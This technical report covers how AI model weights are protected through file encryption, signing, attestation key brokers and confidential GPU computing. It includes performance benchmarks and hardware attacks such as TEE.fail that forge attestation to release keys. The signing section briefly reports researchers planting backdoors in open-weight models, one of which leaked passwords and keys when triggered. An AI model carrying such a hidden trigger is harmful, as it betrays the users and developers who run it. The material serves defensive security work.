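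In this scheme, the model provider ships the weights as an encrypted storage volume and sends the key and the policy to a broker that runs in a protected virtual machine. The broker's location matters because the scheme is meant to keep the weights from the customer's administrators. For the same reason, the provider needs to keep control of the policy, or an administrator could add another program to the approved list.

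NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design with a tighter boundary. It uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each pod in its own small virtual machine. An agent inside that virtual machine requests the model's key from the broker. The physical server's operating system stays outside the boundary, and customers do not have to rewrite their applications.

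All these schemes require regular maintenance by the owner. A software update changes the measurements, so someone has to review each new version and add it to the list before servers can use it. Someone also has to remove old versions with known flaws from the list. If the broker is offline, a restarted server cannot load the model.

### Signing as protection against tampering

An organization that downloads a published model doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but someone may have altered them on the way. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* gives two recent examples. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The altered model leaked a project's passwords and keys when it ran in a coding tool and the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu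 Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

A developer can digitally sign the weights with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. AES-GCM's tag can't show that the weights came from the developer unaltered, because checking it requires the secret key, and anyone who has that key can also produce a valid tag for altered weights.

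The leading format for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The developer computes a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the model and signs a list of the hashes (OpenSSF, 2025). Along with the weights, the list can include the configuration, the training datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This prevents an attacker from altering the model's behavior by changing a file other than the weights. The signature is a separate file, so the model does not change. NVIDIA signs each version of its own models this way.

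Encrypted files can also be signed, but an owner who rewraps the data keys in a CryptoTensors file has to sign it again, because rewrapping changes the header and therefore the file's hash. Quantized models also need a new signature. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an internet draft from March 2026, proposes a method for verifying quantized versions, but it is an individual's proposal and not an adopted standard.

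A valid signature proves where a file came from, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that source. In the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), developers sign specific claims about a model, and users first decide whose claims to accept. A signature will be valid even if the developer trained a backdoor into the model, knowingly or not.

In joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to verify a model's origin before testing its behavior, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. They reason that tests can show how a file behaves but cannot establish what it is. This seems right for backdoors in particular, since a tester is unlikely to find a secret trigger by chance.

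### After the key is released

File encryption protects weights on stolen disks, in forgotten backups and on download sites. Attestation adds protection against customers and cloud operators who hold the file but have no approved machine. Neither keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. In Zhu and colleagues' design, the loader keeps decrypted tensors in the server's main memory, and further copies go to the GPU. Only a protected environment can shield those copies from the server's administrator.

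Even then, a flaw in the approved program could leak the weights. NVIDIA says that its design does not cover such flaws and that applications must secure their own network connections.

The owner also has less control over the model once a broker releases the key. OPAQUE says owners can withdraw access later if their conditions change. A broker can refuse the next key request, but a machine that already has the key can keep running the model until its software deletes the key and the decrypted weights, or somebody shuts it down.

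## How are weights protected while the model runs, and what does it cost?

Once a server has the key, it has to decrypt the weights and pass them to its GPUs. Confidential computing is meant to keep the operator from reading the weights while the server handles them. It encrypts them in some places, but in others the hardware only blocks unauthorized reads, so anyone who gets past that block can read the weights.

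### From storage to the GPU

The program that loads the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never holds. NVIDIA's GPUs rely on Intel's version of this technology, TDX, or AMD's, SEV-SNP. The program copies the encrypted weight file into the virtual machine and decrypts it there.

By default, a GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the weights reach it. When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key. The driver re-encrypts the weights with this key, using AES-GCM, and places them in a "bounce buffer", memory that the rest of the computer can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, then decrypts it and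 checks its authentication tag. Someone who taps the link with a bus analyzer records only encrypted data.

The driver and the GPU each count the messages and use the count as the nonce. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the GPU's count will have increased, so the check will fail. The system should replace the session key before the nonces run out. But according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the August 2025 software could not yet do this on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. It also could not do this in the eight-GPU mode of the older Hopper generation (H100 and H200), where users had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

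The driver also encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an outside study of NVIDIA's design, found that the encryption covers the contents of the control messages but not the data that organizes their queue. The host can find the queue by scanning memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. This does not reveal the weights, but it gives the operator some information about the GPU's activity.

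A newer standard, TDISP, would remove the bounce buffer by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly while hardware encrypts the link. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must support it. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their kind of server.

### Does the GPU encrypt its memory?

While the model runs, its weights sit in HBM, the fast memory beside the GPU's processing cores. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of GPU memory as a defense, describes the weights there as unencrypted but behind an access barrier. Yin and Wang describe them the same way, but Asad and Grunseid do not.

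NVIDIA's documents support this description. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU decrypts data when moving it into protected memory and then processes it. They mention keys for "GPU memories" in passing but describe no step in the data's path that encrypts HBM. NVIDIA's release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its memory chips, but they make no such statement about Hopper or the B200. Asad and Grunseid leave GPU memory out of their list of what the hardware encrypts, though their description is weak evidence because they took NVIDIA's security guarantee as given. The contents of HBM in Hopper GPUs and the B200 are therefore access-controlled but not encrypted.

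The GPU enforces this control in hardware. It reserves a protected region of memory and blocks the processor and other GPUs from reading it. Any part of the chip that can write outside the region must encrypt what it writes there. Confidential mode also disables the chip's debugging port and limits the server's remote management controller to basic health data.

*CloakLM* attributes the lack of encryption to the overhead of decrypting the weights at every read. HBM is also harder to probe than an ordinary memory module because it sits in the same package as the processing cores. The RTX PRO 6000 GPU does encrypt its memory, but that memory is much slower than a B200's. Encryption is also getting harder as memory gets faster. VentureBeat reports about 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, the next generation, which is nearly three times Blackwell's speed.

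### Links between GPUs

GPUs that share a model exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink. The weights normally stay on the GPU that loaded them, so NVLink mainly carries intermediate results computed from users' prompts.

Hopper does not encrypt these links. In its eight-GPU mode, the operator assigns all the GPUs and the switches between them to one virtual machine, and the data between them travels in readable form. Blackwell has encryption circuits for NVLink, but NVIDIA's software did not support them at first. In August 2025 a confidential virtual machine could use only one B200. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver, in a thread on NVIDIA's forum titled *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

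| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Access control only | Access control only |
| NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

### The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design

Because the hardware cannot stop an approved program from leaking the weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out principles for the software. Their design centers on a program that decrypts the weights, receives prompts and returns answers. The program should contain no secrets of its own, because others can inspect it, and it should work with many models so it rarely needs to change. It communicates only through a fixed tunnel to the host machine, which passes encrypted weights in and answers out.

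The model owner, the cloud provider and the customer all depend on this program, so all three should be able to read its source code and check that the running program matches it. A model owner who built the program alone could hide a function that copies prompts, and a cloud provider who did so could hide one that copies weights. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. The developers should also remove every third-party library the program doesn't need, since a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

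A cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note in the white paper that an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the model.

Some accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) have their own trusted execution environment (TEE). Such a chip could in principle obtain the decryption key itself, so the main processor would only pass along data it could not read. NVIDIA's GPUs instead share a key with the main processor. The processor handles decrypted weights before encrypting them again for the GPU, so it needs a TEE too.

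An accelerator without a TEE can be attached to the processor's TEE. The processor or hypervisor can then let only the protected program use the accelerator. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine can serve as the TEE, with the accelerator assigned to it. This is simpler, but it exposes the operating system and its services to attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that neither arrangement is fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator would still need its own memory encryption and isolation, with its debugging features disabled.

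The white paper presents a reference design and does not report tests of a working system. It also excludes the links between accelerators, which the largest models depend on.

### How much speed is lost on B200 GPUs?

Asad and Grunseid measured how much performance is lost to confidential computing on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same GPUs and disks. They restarted the machine before each run because leftover state from earlier work can distort the result. In one early run without a restart, a workload that actually loses 2% appeared to lose 16%.

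Both authors work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from low overhead figures. They tested speed but not whether the protection holds.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, adapted software | About 1% slower (median), 6.5% at worst |
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, stock software | 34–39% slower |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% slower |
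| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% slower |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% slower |

The results for four and eight GPUs are medians of five runs with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time. Many of the other results come from single runs, which vary by about 2 percentage points. Two runs of the eight-GPU test with the same settings gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%.

The difference between well-configured and stock software greatly affects the budget. A company with 1,000 servers needs about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 540 more to make up for a 35% loss.

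### The cost of sending commands

The processor directs the GPU by sending it commands, each of which starts a piece of work such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command takes 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it. The arithmetic runs at almost the same speed with or without protection.

The model generates text in steps, and each step produces one token for every request in the current batch. The added time per step is therefore

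commands per step × extra time per command = 185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms.

The example comes from a 9-billion-parameter model answering eight requests at once on one B200, using the serving program vLLM. It produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. At eight tokens per step, those speeds work out to 4.5 and 6.8 milliseconds per step, so protection added about 2.3 milliseconds to each step.

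The close match with the formula is weaker evidence than it seems, because Asad and Grunseid appear to have arrived at 185 commands by dividing the measured delay by the delay per command. In a separate synthetic test, 181 commands added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. The delay per command also rose to 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode, and at that rate 185 commands would add 5.7 milliseconds. The formula shows what causes the delay but can underestimate it, and Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor.

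Larger batches reduce this slowdown because each step takes longer and produces more tokens, while the delay added to each step stays roughly the same. Adding 2.2 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step reduces speed by about 33%. If a larger batch makes the step last 15 milliseconds, the same delay reduces speed by about 13%.

A more effective remedy is to send fewer commands. With a CUDA graph, an NVIDIA software feature, the processor records a sequence of commands once and then has the GPU replay it with a single command. In the synthetic test, protection made a step 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 4% longer when one graph covered the whole step. Graphs help less in real serving programs. The version of vLLM tested split its graph at every layer's attention operation, which relates each token to earlier ones, so it still sent many commands.

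### The cost of waiting for tokens

The largest losses came instead from waiting for the GPU to send new tokens back to the processor after each step. Serving programs normally avoid this wait by starting the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the program waits for it to finish before starting the next step.

The throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 simultaneous requests fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 39%. The GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. Larger batches did not reduce the loss, which was 34% with 16 requests.

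The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread so that the main program can continue. Asad and Grunseid tested software with this change and report a loss of under 1% for what they call the same workload. But their results table for the adapted software covers a 72-billion-parameter model, whose steps take longer, so a fixed delay matters less. They also report that the change cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed, which suggests that it helps faster models too.

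A model that cannot start the next step early loses less performance. One such model, with 120 billion parameters, lost only 2 to 3% without the new worker thread.

### The cost of traffic between GPUs

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting NVLink also slows communication between them. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18%. They report a 10% loss for the operations models use to exchange results among all the GPUs, but the speeds they list for these show a loss of 13 to 16%. Small transfers slowed more, taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

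How much encryption slows the model depends on how much time the GPUs spend waiting for each other's data. If they spend 20% of a step waiting and encryption makes the wait 15% longer, the whole step takes 3% longer. Larger batches do not remove this slowdown because they also produce more data to exchange.

Engineers can reduce the traffic by changing how they divide the model. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so the GPUs have to combine their results in every layer. In expert parallelism, each GPU holds different "experts", parts of the model that are active only for some tokens. In data parallelism, the GPUs handle different requests.

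Asad and Grunseid compared a 229-billion-parameter model that used tensor parallelism for its attention layers with a 397-billion-parameter model that did not. As prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% for the first model and fell from 11% to 2% for the second. The models also differed in size and ran on different numbers of GPUs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parallelism. But the opposite trends fit the explanation that longer prompts add encrypted traffic when attention is split across GPUs, and otherwise mostly add computation, which makes the fixed overhead a smaller share of the total.

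Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the slowdown. Protection slowed the 229-billion-parameter model half as much on four GPUs as on eight, and the model still produced 94% as many tokens per second on four as on eight.

The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. Before producing its first token, a model processes the whole prompt, and the GPUs wait while they exchange a lot of data. With 1,024-token prompts, the eight-GPU system lost 14% of its speed when answers were 256 tokens long but only about 1% when they were 2,048 tokens long. A service that classifies documents in a few words would therefore lose a larger share of its speed than one that writes long reports.

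### Training

During training, the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step, and encrypting this traffic accounts for the whole slowdown. On eight GPUs, encryption increased the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%, for a 41-billion-parameter model that used 16-bit numbers. A 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer.

Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer in confidential mode, well above the headline range of 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid explain that the smaller format speeds up the arithmetic but not the traffic, so traffic takes up a larger share of each step. They recommend 16-bit training in confidential mode.

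The benchmark covered only one server, while the largest models train on thousands of GPUs in many servers. Its training figures are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of protecting a leading model from the start of training, as some of the proposals for dangerous models would require.

### Other GPUs

Three other tests from 2026 give a wide range of results. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server, using serving software adapted for confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced speed by 2.0 to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA's claim of "up to 98%" of normal speed describes the favorable cases. The results are close to Asad and Grunseid's, but both teams have a commercial interest in reporting small losses.

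The highest losses were on older chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of the Mozilla-owned company Anonym, tested two models on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, calculated as a share of the protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, which the B200 benchmark uses, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

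With the larger model, the protected server also reached its limit sooner, at 32 simultaneous requests compared with 40 for the unprotected one. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without it. A company that tests only under light load could therefore buy too few servers. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15 to 25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic.

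*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a throughput overhead of 62.8% for a single request and 35.0% for a batch of 64, using an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200. It is unclear whether these are percentages of the protected or the unprotected speed. They are probably percentages of the protected speed, which would mean that the server lost about 39% and 26% of its original speed. Losing 62.8% of the original speed would have increased the time between tokens by about 170%, but the paper reports an increase of 73.9%.

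These tests do not show that Hopper is slower than Blackwell in confidential mode. They used smaller models, and neither paper reports using the separate worker thread. On stock software, a small model slowed down just as much on a B200. The prompts and answers in the H200 test were also only 128 tokens long, so fixed delays had a large effect.

The *ENCLAVEX* system adds another layer of protection. Like Confidential AI's scheme, it checks the individual application before releasing a key, here to guard against a cluster administrator who opens a command line inside the confidential virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues found no measurable slowdown from this layer beyond the overhead of the confidential virtual machine and GPU.

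### Loading, start-up and multiple servers

Loading a model can take longer than the earlier estimate, which assumed 10 gigabytes per second from processor to GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second in another test, compared with 51.6 without protection. At 3.5, one terabyte of weights would take nearly five minutes over one path, or about 36 seconds split across eight GPUs. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single processor core, and adding threads does not speed it up.

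The slow link is a serious problem for servers that keep some of the weights or the key-value cache in ordinary memory and fetch them as needed. Asad and Grunseid advise against this in confidential mode.

They did not measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or how long attestation takes. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

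They also did not test models spread over several servers. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through their network cards without involving the main processors, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors of both servers. This is a particular problem for large services that process prompts on some servers and generate answers on others, because they must move the key-value cache between servers quickly.

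NVIDIA is extending protection from one server to a whole rack with its 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 system. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the system will run nearly as fast with encryption as without it.

### Lost monitoring and debugging tools

Engineers use counters inside the GPU to find out why a program is slow. An attacker could use the same counters to infer what the GPU is doing, so confidential mode disables them. In this mode, NVIDIA's profiling program cannot trace work on the GPU, and the standard timers can return negative values.

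The broken timers can also slow the model down. Serving software often times several versions of an operation and chooses the fastest, so with unreliable timings it may choose a slower one. The adapted software uses a different clock on the GPU. Other restrictions are harder to avoid. For example, confidential mode blocks a feature that sends the same data to several GPUs at once, so programs have to use another method.

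NVIDIA provides a development mode that encrypts data in transit but leaves the performance counters on. According to its release notes, a GPU in this mode will fail attestation, so a properly configured key broker will not give it the key to real weights. Engineers therefore have to use a test model to look for problems, or rely on CPU measurements and the overall speed of the service.

### Who uses confidential GPUs?

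Several cloud companies offer confidential GPUs or plan to. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 providers that are adopting NVIDIA's technology, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave. Google Cloud rents the kind of machine that Wang and colleagues tested. "Adopting" can mean anything from a trial to a full service, and the list does not show how many customers run models this way.

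VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75% of organizations said they were adopting confidential computing. The survey came from the market research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. The figure covers all confidential computing, including its use for databases and other work without GPUs.

The same hardware can protect users' data, the weights or both, and NVIDIA markets it for both. The *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's Confidential Containers design, which is now generally available, describe the design as a way for regulated industries to protect models and sensitive data on infrastructure they do not trust.

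Public examples of systems that protect users' data are easier to find than ones that protect weights. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic pointed to two implementations that protected prompts and answers, a sample project for Amazon's cloud and an exploratory system on H100s, but gave no example that protected weights. A customer protecting prompts has to verify the server before sending them, while a model owner protecting weights has to verify it before releasing the key that decrypts them. A service can therefore keep prompts secret from the cloud provider and still leave an unprotected copy of the weights in storage.

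## Which attacks defeat this hardware protection, and would purpose-built hardware do better?

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that steals secret keys from the protected memory of current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data in the same way.

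### How server processors encrypt memory

A server processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Intel and AMD use XTS for this, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, the same mode that protects disks. It turns a 16-byte block P at memory address a into

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T_a) ⊕ T_a.

K is a secret key, and T_a is a number that the processor derives from the address with a second secret key. Because of T_a, the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted block.

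AES-GCM avoids this by using a new nonce for each message. A processor that did the same would have to store a nonce and a tag for every small piece of memory, and fetch them along with the data.

Intel's earliest TEEs came close to this. They used SGX, which protects a part of a program's memory called an enclave, and which Intel first sold in PC processors. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that this version used randomized encryption. It also detected replay, in which an attacker records an encrypted block and puts it back after the program has changed it. To do this, the processor kept counters for the protected memory, guarded them with further levels of counters, and stored the top level on the chip.

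This tree of counters limited the size of an enclave. Goodin gives the maximum as 256 megabytes, and Chuang and colleagues give it as 512. Each additional level multiplies the protected memory by eight, explain Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021. Growing from 256 megabytes to 1 terabyte is a factor of

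2⁴⁰ ÷ 2²⁸ = 4,096 = 8⁴,

so the tree would need four more levels, and each level can mean another trip to memory. Intel dropped the tree on its servers and switched to XTS. Intel now supports enclaves of up to 1 terabyte.

The table compares the protection each design offers against someone who can tap or alter the link to the memory chips. The ratings come from Johnson and colleagues and from an Intel technical paper (2026). TDX is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines.

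| Protection against a physical attacker | Early SGX | Server SGX and TDX | The same, in integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detects altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detects replayed data | Yes | No | No |

Newer Intel servers offer an optional integrity mode, in which the processor stores a check code of about 28 bits with every 64 bytes of data. This uses space that memory normally uses to correct errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. The code cannot detect a replay, because the attacker restores the old data and its old code together. The encryption also remains deterministic.

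### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Suppose a program keeps a digit from 0 to 3 in one 16-byte block at a fixed address. Someone who watches the memory link sees only encrypted blocks, shortened here to two characters each:

- while the program starts: 7F, C2, 1A, E9
- later: C2, C2, 7F, E9, C2

If the watcher knows that the program always counts from 0 to 3 when it starts, the first line reveals that 7F means 0, C2 means 1, 1A means 2 and E9 means 3. The watcher can then read the later digits as 1, 1, 0, 3 and 1 without learning the encryption key. Even without knowing the starting count, the watcher could tell from repeated values which of the later digits were equal.

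Cryptographic keys are most at risk. Signing software often splits its secret key into short pieces and looks up a precomputed value for each piece in a small table. Chuang and colleagues matched the encrypted values to the entries in such a table and recovered an Intel key from a single signature. Constant-time code, a standard defense against attackers who learn secrets by measuring delays, does not help because the encrypted values still repeat.

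Weights are harder to recover with this method. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a simple dictionary. The weights also stay the same while the model runs, so an attacker watching a block sees the same encrypted data each time and has nothing to compare it to. Stealing a key that unlocks the weights would be a better approach.

### What the researchers demonstrated

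Each Intel server processor has a signing key that Intel has certified. The processor uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key from a server that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports with any content on any computer. Goodin notes that the computer doesn't need an Intel processor.

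The result for AMD was narrower. On AMD's recent Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, inside a confidential virtual machine. They do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's own attestation reports. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not stop someone who taps the memory link.

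The researchers could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, without breaking into NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's attestation reports did not show which virtual machine a GPU was serving. Trusted software inside the processor's TEE would normally prevent this by requesting the report from the GPU it actually uses, but a forged processor report removes that safeguard. In two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, the workload passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected.

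In a test against Secret Network, a blockchain service that runs its software in SGX enclaves, the researchers succeeded without forging reports or taking the attestation keys. They extracted the application's own private key from its enclave and used it to get the network's master key. Protecting Intel's signing keys better would therefore not be enough, because any program that handles a secret key in this kind of memory can leak it.

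The equipment costs under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work. That is within the budget RAND assigns to the weakest category of attacker, although such an attacker would still need the skill and access to the machine. Goodin reports that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase and does not have to be reconnected after the attack succeeds. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

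### How a forged report releases the key

Suppose an owner puts an encrypted weight file on a public website, and a key broker releases the data key to any genuine Intel server that runs an approved program. An attacker with a stolen signing key can send the broker a forged report from an ordinary computer. The report passes all the broker's checks and contains the attacker's own public key, so the broker encrypts the data key for the attacker, who can then decrypt the weights. If the broker also requires a GPU report, the attacker can borrow one.

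The attacker doesn't need physical access to a machine that runs the model. They can buy one processor secondhand, attack it at home, and use it to threaten every owner whose broker accepts all genuine processors of that type. Guards at the owner's data center don't prevent this unless the broker also checks which individual processor sent the request.

### Related attacks, and attacks on GPUs

Two similar attacks appeared shortly before TEE.fail, and both worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also built dictionaries of encrypted data. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead made two memory addresses point to the same location, which let the researchers read and change an enclave's contents. Intel says its integrity mode gives additional protection against this method. TEE.fail extended the dictionary approach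 to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on weights staying the same, because the intermediate results of a calculation do change, and they depend on the weights.

Researchers have also begun to attack the GPU itself. *GPUBreach* (2026) gains unauthorized privileges on a GPU using Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in neighboring rows. Such attacks matter for weights because Hopper GPUs and the B200 control access to their memory but do not encrypt it.

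*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a weaker leak. GPUs in one server share its main memory, so one GPU's work can delay another's, and the delays reveal information about how much memory the first is using. *CloakLM* notes that timing attacks through shared connections reveal only coarse facts, such as a model's size or architecture.

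### Can vendors leave out physical attacks?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are designed to stop. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for this reason. It told Goodin that its technology can help against someone who reads the memory chips after the server has shut down, but does not cover someone who taps the memory bus while the server runs. Intel also keeps its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

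Intel disclosed the weakness in 2021, when Johnson and colleagues wrote that the new encryption protects only against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once, not one who watches it change. TEE.fail later showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit it.

Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their hardware is meant to stop, but Goodin found that NVIDIA had advertised protection against anyone with physical access to the servers, and that an Anthropic post about confidential chats had said the technology protects against physical attacks. Research on AI security also excludes these attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), an attestation system for large models, puts both tapped memory and swapped GPUs out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves should protect against.

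How much the exclusion matters depends on who controls the building. An AI company that runs its model in its own data center can reasonably combine TEEs with guards, cameras and locked racks. TEEs limit what administrators can do remotely, and the physical measures make it hard to tap the memory.

Renting from a large cloud provider is riskier, because the owner depends on the provider's guards and cannot inspect them. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement. A government might also order the provider to carry out the attack.

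The exclusion matters most when the owner ships weights to a customer's site. *AI Security Priorities* lists this use as a benefit of confidential computing, since developers of closed models could run them on hardware they do not own and still control the weights. But the customer controls the server and its operating system, which meets both conditions for TEE.fail, and has as much time as the attack takes. The vendor does not promise protection against it. A contract and the risk of getting caught may still deter an ordinary business, but they are unlikely to deter a foreign state that can enter the building or give orders to the company that runs it. An owner who could not accept the theft of a model should not send it to such a site on today's hardware.

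### Guarding, listing and revoking machines

The most useful immediate step is for brokers to be more selective about which servers they accept. Chuang and colleagues describe two ways to do this, which several blockchain services are adopting. The broker can require proof that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or it can accept only individually listed processors in guarded locations. Intel says platform owners can support such a list by identifying the certificates of the machines they control.

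A list of approved processors would stop the attacker with a secondhand processor, unless that processor was on it. It would not stop a customer whose own server the owner has approved. An owner who relies on a list also needs to know where each processor has been since it left the factory. Someone could extract a key months or years before a company installs the processor, as a user named Elod pointed out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum.

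Revocation is a weaker remedy because it can happen only after someone discovers the theft, which may leave no trace in the broker's logs. It also cannot recover weights that a thief has already decrypted.

Programmers can also make repeated data look different. The researchers suggest putting a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data and changing it so that the 16-byte block never repeats. Intel warns that adding a random value only once just makes the dictionary larger, so the value has to change with every write. This doubles the memory used, which is trivial for a 32-byte key but prohibitive for a terabyte of weights. Protecting only the keys would still be worthwhile, since they are the easier target. But model owners can do this only in their own software, and Intel would have to change the program that handles its attestation keys.

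### Scrambling GPU memory with CloakLM

These remedies do not help if an attacker copies the contents of GPU memory. *CloakLM*, released in June 2026, proposes to make such a copy hard to use. Serving programs normally place weights in long, continuous stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them. An attacker with a raw copy can use that order to work out where each layer begins and ends.

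CloakLM disrupts the order with three software measures. It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer follow the model's structure. It also puts each 2-megabyte page of weights at a random place in the GPU's physical memory, and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. Finally, it fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

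The researchers tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters on NVIDIA L40S cards. With CloakLM, the share of address ranges backed by continuous physical memory fell from over 90% to under 3% in the two models for which they report it. They then copied the GPU's memory and tried different page orders, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

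The runtime overhead was too small to measure as long as the pages moved no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Each shuffle took roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds longer for the 30-billion-parameter one. The paper reports this delay as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which matches the measured times only if each weight takes up one byte. At two bytes per weight, it would be a little under 0.6 seconds per gigabyte. If the delay grew in proportion to model size, a one-terabyte model would take 10 to 18 minutes longer to load.

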